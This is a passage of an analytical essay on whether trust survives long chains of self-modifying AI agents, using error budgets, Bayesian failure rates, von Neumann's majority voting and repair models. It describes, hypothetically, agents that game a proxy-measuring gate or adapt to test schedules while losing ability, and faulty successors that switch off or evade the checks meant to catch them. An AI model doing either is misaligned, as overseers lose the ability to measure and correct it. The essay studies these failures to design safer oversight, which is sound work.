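3. Every further update does the same with two more of the slow tasks.
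4. After five updates, the measured score is 5 and the true score is 5.

Every update raises the score the gate measures, so the gate makes no mistake and uses none of the error budget, yet the agent has lost half its ability. Giving each change a smaller share of the budget or running more trials under the same time limit would not help. An occasional test with a longer limit would reveal the loss, but Moser and colleagues leave open how fast the true score can fall if the agent adapts to the schedule of these tests.

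A successor's score may also poorly predict how good its own successors will be. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) studied coding agents that rewrite their own code and found that an agent's benchmark score correlated only weakly with how well its descendants did. They obtained better agents by judging each one on the pooled results of its descendants. Wu and colleagues accept a similar limit, because their certificate compares the candidate with the current version, not what would follow from choosing each.

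### Stopping after a fixed number of changes

If the designer allows only a fixed number of modifications, the shares no longer need to shrink. With a budget of 5 per cent and 1,000 modifications, each step can get 0.005 per cent. The Hoeffding test then needs about 12,400 trials per step, or 12.4 million in total. The shrinking schedule needs about 19.1 million for the same 1,000 steps, because it gives about 83 per cent of the budget to the first three steps and leaves very small shares for the rest.

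*Huxley-Gödel Machine* uses a fixed horizon of this kind in its analysis. Each self-modification uses one unit of a budget, and only the quality of the final agent matters. An agent with many modifications left may therefore benefit from improving its ability to improve itself, while at the last modification only the successor's own performance counts.

The guarantee ends with the last permitted step, when the agent is probably at its most capable. If it set the number of steps too low, it must either forgo useful changes or get somebody to grant it a new budget. Suppose it gets another 5 per cent for every 1,000 modifications. Each block of 1,000 then behaves like a single step with a possible error of 5 per cent, so the guaranteed survival probability again decays geometrically and drops below a half after 14 blocks.

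The designer can prevent this by halving the budget at each renewal, from 5 per cent to 2.5, then 1.25, and so on. The budgets never total more than 10 per cent, and each halving adds only about 870 trials to every test. Like the earlier schedule of shrinking shares for an endless chain, this covers only the errors that more trials can reduce.

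## Shared causes, re-checking and repair: chains whose failure rate changes

An error budget limits total risk by making each approval stricter than the last. Trust can also last without such a schedule if the steps share a cause, so that early successes are evidence about later steps, or if later agents find and repair the faults of earlier ones.

### One method and one doubt

Suppose an agent makes all its modifications by one method, such as a particular way of testing candidates, and is 99 per cent sure that the method is sound, meaning it never damages the goal. In the worst case, an unsound method destroys the goal at the first modification. The chain then survives if and only if the method is sound, so the survival probability is 0.99 after one step and still 0.99 after a billion.

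The chain rule gives the same answer. The error rate at step 1 is 1 per cent. If step 1 succeeds, the method must be sound, so the error rate at every later step is zero and the product is 0.99 × 1 × 1 × … = 0.99. If an unsound method instead causes an error in only one modification out of a hundred, the probability of survival after n modifications is 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.99^n, which starts higher and falls towards 0.99.

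People who expect trust to decay geometrically over a billion steps tend to have in mind errors that occur independently at each step, such as those caused by cosmic rays or slips of attention. Their critics are concerned with flaws in the method, such as a wrong definition or a bug in the checking program, which affect the whole chain if they are present at all.

The doubt stays at 1 per cent only as long as the method stays the same. A survey, *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026), points out that a system may revise the mechanism that selects its successors, for example by relaxing the criteria for acceptance. Anyone who relied on a guarantee about the old mechanism then has to check it again. If the agent replaces its method every 100 modifications, and each replacement adds an independent doubt of 1 per cent, trust is 0.99^10, or about 0.90, after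 1,000 modifications and about 0.37 after 10,000. Trust again decays geometrically, but a hundred times more slowly, because only changes of method add doubt.

The martingale that Steinhardt proposed as an alternative to logic describes shared risks more generally. Let X measure the agent's quality from 0 to 1, where 0 is a catastrophe that nobody can undo. Suppose that, whatever has happened so far, the expected next value of X is at least its present value. If X starts at 0.99, its expected value after n steps is at least 0.99. Since X is never more than 1, the probability that it is above zero is at least its expected value. So, for any n, the agent has at least a 99 per cent chance of having avoided catastrophe.

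This allows risky steps. When X is 0.99, the agent may take a 1 per cent chance of X falling to 0 if success would raise it to 1. The agent's probability that the method is sound changes in exactly this way at step 1 of the example above. But the permitted risk shrinks as X approaches 1, because there is less to gain. At 0.999, the agent can accept at most a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe. The hard part is finding a measurable quantity that behaves like X for a real system, and the argument doesn't help with that.

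### An unknown failure rate

An agent usually won't know whether its method is simply sound or unsound. It may instead think that each step fails with some fixed but unknown probability x, independently of the other steps given x. The agent could express this uncertainty with the Beta(1, 99) distribution, which has density 99(1 − x)^98 and a mean of 1 per cent. Under this distribution, there is about a 9 per cent chance that x is below 0.1 per cent and about a 37 per cent chance that it is above 1 per cent.

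If the agent knew x, the survival probability after n steps would be (1 − x)^n. Averaging over the possible values of x gives

∫ (1 − x)^n × 99(1 − x)^98 dx = 99 ∫ (1 − x)^(n+98) dx = 99/(99 + n),

with both integrals running from 0 to 1.

We can also derive this step by step. The chance of failure at step 1 is the mean rate, 1/100. Each success is evidence that the rate is low, and for this distribution the mean falls to 1/101 after one success, 1/102 after two, and so on. The survival probability is therefore 99/100 × 100/101 × 101/102 × …, where each numerator cancels the denominator before it, so the product of the first n factors is 99/(99 + n).

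| Steps | Known rate of 1% | Unknown rate, mean 1% | Method sound with probability 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| 1,000 | 0.00004 | 0.09 | 0.99 |
| 10,000 | practically 0 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

All three agents would report a 1 per cent chance of failure at the first step, but by step 1,000 their trust differs by a factor of more than 20,000. We can therefore learn very little about a long chain from the first-step figure alone.

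In the middle column, trust still approaches zero because the error probabilities 1/100, 1/101, 1/102 and so on have an infinite sum, but it does so far more slowly. The trust that remains after 1,000 steps comes mostly from the possibility that the failure rate was below one in a thousand all along. Trust in a long chain therefore depends mainly on how much probability the agent gives to very small rates. An agent that gave 30 per cent to a rate of exactly zero would never trust the chain less than 30 per cent. If an agent were instead sure that the rate was at least one in a million, for example because of hardware faults, its trust would eventually fall geometrically.

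An agent late in the chain can be more confident than the first one was. If it knows that 900 steps have succeeded, it estimates a one-in-a-thousand chance that the next step will fail. But a fault that also makes agents misjudge success would leave the same record, so the agent has to know that the steps really succeeded.

### The theorem that nobody proved

The forum post *Naturalistic trust among AIs* has a parable about trust without checking. A young mathematician tells you a surprising theorem. She heard it from her thesis adviser, who uses exactly the same system of reasoning as she does and never states a theorem without checking it. The adviser heard it from an earlier adviser, and so on back forever, in a world that has no beginning. Everyone in the chain has verified that the previous person reasons correctly, but nobody has ever proved the theorem.

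The post uses this to explain why the Löbian obstacle might be reasonable. Someone must have done the work a finite number of links away, so some quantity has to decrease as you go back along the chain. In the tower of theories, that quantity is the strength of the system. The post argues instead for Weaver's simpler suggestion, which lets an agent act on a proof that a proof exists, or on a proof of that, to any depth, provided that it knows the depth. An adviser who learns the theorem from a colleague's report at depth 1,584 has to pass it on with a depth of at least 1,585. The depths therefore decrease back to the person who proved the theorem, and nobody along the way needs a weaker system.

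Real chains have a beginning, but according to the post, ordinary mathematics can describe chains without one, so a flawed rule of trust would fail in theory even if it were never applied to such a chain in practice. Suppose we add to arithmetic the rule that whatever the enlarged system proves is true. Applying the advisers' story to 0 = 1 then gives a formal proof of a contradiction.

In the comments, one reader thought the obstacle and its remedy too fragile to matter, because neither holds if the theorem-prover has even a tiny chance of error, as every real one does. The reply was that a real reasoner would indeed need probabilities, but nobody yet understood how to assign them to logical statements. The problems might vanish in a probabilistic setting, though there was no strong reason to expect it. An AI would probably still use ordinary logic to reason about another AI's source code,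 and probabilities to connect the result to an imperfect processor.

A commenter in the same discussion proposed giving every imported statement a probability, so that trust weakens with each link. Eventually somebody needs the statement badly enough to check it, so the chain should be able to supply a full proof on demand. This would happen roughly every N steps, and whoever receives the proof would become a new authority on the statement. The commenter thought people already behave roughly this way, and that anyone claiming it can't work therefore has a lot to prove.

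Re-checking does work for theorems. If each handover has a 1 per cent chance of garbling a statement, and every twentieth recipient demands the proof, confidence just before a check is 0.99^20, or about 0.82. If the check passes a false statement one time in a thousand, the doubt that remains after a pass is about one in 4,500. Each check starts again from the proof, so these small doubts don't add up over a thousand handovers. In the parable, the first demand for a proof would have exposed the gap within twenty advisers. The number of steps until the next proof is another quantity that decreases until the chain reaches someone who has done the work.

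A fault that fools every checker would survive no matter how often they checked. Another commenter noticed that the same problem can arise within a single AI. On Saturday, the AI trusts X because it remembers knowing X on Friday, and on Friday it trusted X because it remembered knowing it on Thursday. But somebody may have written X into its memory. Re-deriving X occasionally also protects against this.

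Successors are harder to check than theorems. Another commenter observed that the advisers' problem disappears if the first adviser really proves things and all the others simply assume their predecessor can be trusted, but that MIRI wanted agents to trust their successors, for an unlimited number of generations. Agent 1 can't demand proofs from agents that don't exist yet, so it can only rely on later agents to keep checking and to have something definite to check against, such as a stored copy of the original goal.

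### Faults against repairs

Suppose that later agents do keep checking. At each step, a sound agent has a 1 per cent chance of producing a faulty successor, and a faulty agent has a 20 per cent chance of producing a sound one, because some check catches the fault. If s is the probability that the present agent is sound, the next value is

0.99 × s + 0.20 × (1 − s) = 0.20 + 0.79 × s.

The value of s stops changing at 0.20/0.21, or about 0.952. The distance from that level shrinks by 21 per cent at each step, so a chain that begins sound has s = 0.957 after ten steps, 0.953 after twenty, and about 0.952 from then on. At that level, about 0.95 per cent of all chains become faulty at each step and the same share are repaired.

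In general, s settles at r/(f + r), where f is the chance of a fault and r the chance of repair, so its long-run value depends only on the ratio of the two. For s to settle at 99 per cent, repair has to be 99 times as likely as a new fault. If r is 20 per cent, f has to be about 0.2 per cent.

The chance that no agent in this chain has ever been faulty still falls as 0.99^n, to 0.00004 after 1,000 steps. Over those steps, the chain typically has nine or ten faulty spells, each lasting about five agents, so the thousandth agent is probably sound anyway.

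The machinery that does the checking can also fail. In his lectures *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (1952, printed in 1956), the mathematician John von Neumann asked how accurate a machine can be if each component errs with probability ε. His first example of the effect of errors is a loop that should store a signal for ever by feeding its output back into itself. If the loop errs at a rate of ε per cycle, the chance that it still holds the right signal drifts towards one half. This is the repair model with equal rates of error and repair, since only a second error can undo the first. With ε at 1 per cent, the chance falls to 57 per cent after 100 cycles.

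Von Neumann's remedy is to run three copies of a machine and take a majority vote. Each copy is wrong with probability η, and the component that takes the vote errs with probability ε.

1. At least two of three independent copies are wrong with probability 3η² − 2η³.
2. The result is wrong if the majority is wrong and the voter works, or if the majority is right and the voter errs.
3. The new error is therefore ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³).

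With ε at 1 per cent and η at 10 per cent, one round of voting reduces the error to 3.7 per cent. A second vote, among three copies of that system, reduces it to 1.4 per cent, and with further rounds it settles at 1.03 per cent. For small ε, the final level is about ε + 3ε². It can't drop below ε, because the last component can always fail.

This works only if ε is below 1/6. Above that threshold, the voters add errors faster than they remove them, and repeated voting drives the error to one half, where the output carries no information. Other constructions have different thresholds. In *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise of k-Input Gates for Reliable Computation*, Evans and Schulman (2003) later found the exact limit for formulas built from components with an odd number of inputs.

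The figure of 1/6 assumes that the three inputs should agree. A computing machine also has to combine signals that differ, and the errors in those signals add up. Von Neumann's full construction, which alternates such steps with votes, therefore needs ε below 0.73 per cent. It also triples the number of components for every layer of computation, so a calculation 160 layers deep would take more components than there are electrons in the universe.

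He found a way that needs fewer components, by carrying each signal on a bundle of thousands of lines. A bundle means "yes" if at least 93 per cent of its lines are active and "no" if at most 7 per cent are. Each working stage tends to increase the errors in a bundle, so a restoring stage follows it, mixing the lines at random and pushing the bundle back towards all lines active or none. The method works only if ε is below about 1.1 per cent. At 0.5 per cent, a stage malfunctions about 3 times in 100 with 1,000 lines, but only about 3 times in 10 billion with 10,000.

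A bundle of any fixed size still has a tiny chance of malfunctioning, so over a long enough run the decay returns at that rate. Longer runs need only slightly larger bundles. According to Gacs and Reif (1988), von Neumann's design replaces n perfect components with a number of imperfect ones proportional to n log n. Information stored anywhere in such a machine decays unless something actively maintains it (Gács 1986).

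Unlike the model with a fixed 20 per cent chance of repair, voting works only if most of the copies are already sound. If more than half have the wrong goal, voting gives the rest that goal too. A common cause of failure protects a chain, where every step has to succeed, but it undermines voting, because three copies that always fail together are wrong as often as one. Von Neumann mixed the lines at random to avoid such shared failures, since otherwise a machine may be one that "remembers its mistakes, so to speak", and repeats them. He also called his assumption of a constant, independent ε unrealistic.

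### Where repair fails

A steady 95 per cent share of sound agents is reassuring only if faulty agents do no lasting harm. Suppose each faulty agent in the repair model has a 1 per cent chance of causing permanent harm, such as destroying the records or killing people. About one agent in twenty is faulty, so the risk is about 0.05 per cent per step. The chance that no such harm has happened then halves every 1,500 steps or so, even though the share of sound agents stays the same. The first section's multiplication still applies to this kind of harm, with a smaller ε.

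The check may also consistently miss some faults. An agent that misunderstands its goal will probably apply the same misunderstanding when it looks for mistakes, and a gate that measures a proxy will pass any loss that doesn't change the proxy.

Worse, a faulty successor may switch off the check. Suppose one fault in ten does this, and nobody can then repair the chain. At each step, about 95 per cent of the chains that still have a working check are sound, and 1 per cent of those sound chains develop a fault. So 0.95 × 0.01 × 0.1, or roughly 0.1 per cent, of the chains with a working check lose it at each step.

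| Steps | Sound, no repair | Sound, with repair | Sound, if one fault in ten disables the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| 1,000 | 0.00004 | 0.95 | 0.37 |
| 10,000 | practically 0 | 0.95 | 0.00007 |

Geometric decay returns, with a half-life of about 720 steps. A fault that the check can never recognise has the same effect as one that disables it, so the last column also describes a check that always misses a tenth of all faults. Faster repair hardly helps, because the chain would still lose about 0.1 per cent per step even if every repairable fault disappeared at the next step. Protecting the check helps much more. If only one fault in a thousand could disable it, the half-life would be about 73,000 steps.

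The simplest protection is to put the check where the successors can't rewrite it, as Wu and colleagues did with their gate. But a check that never changes will have to judge agents that think in ways its designers didn't foresee, and the share of faults it misses may grow along the chain. If the check went from missing a tenth of faults to missing all of them, the loss per step would rise from 0.1 per cent back to 1 per cent.
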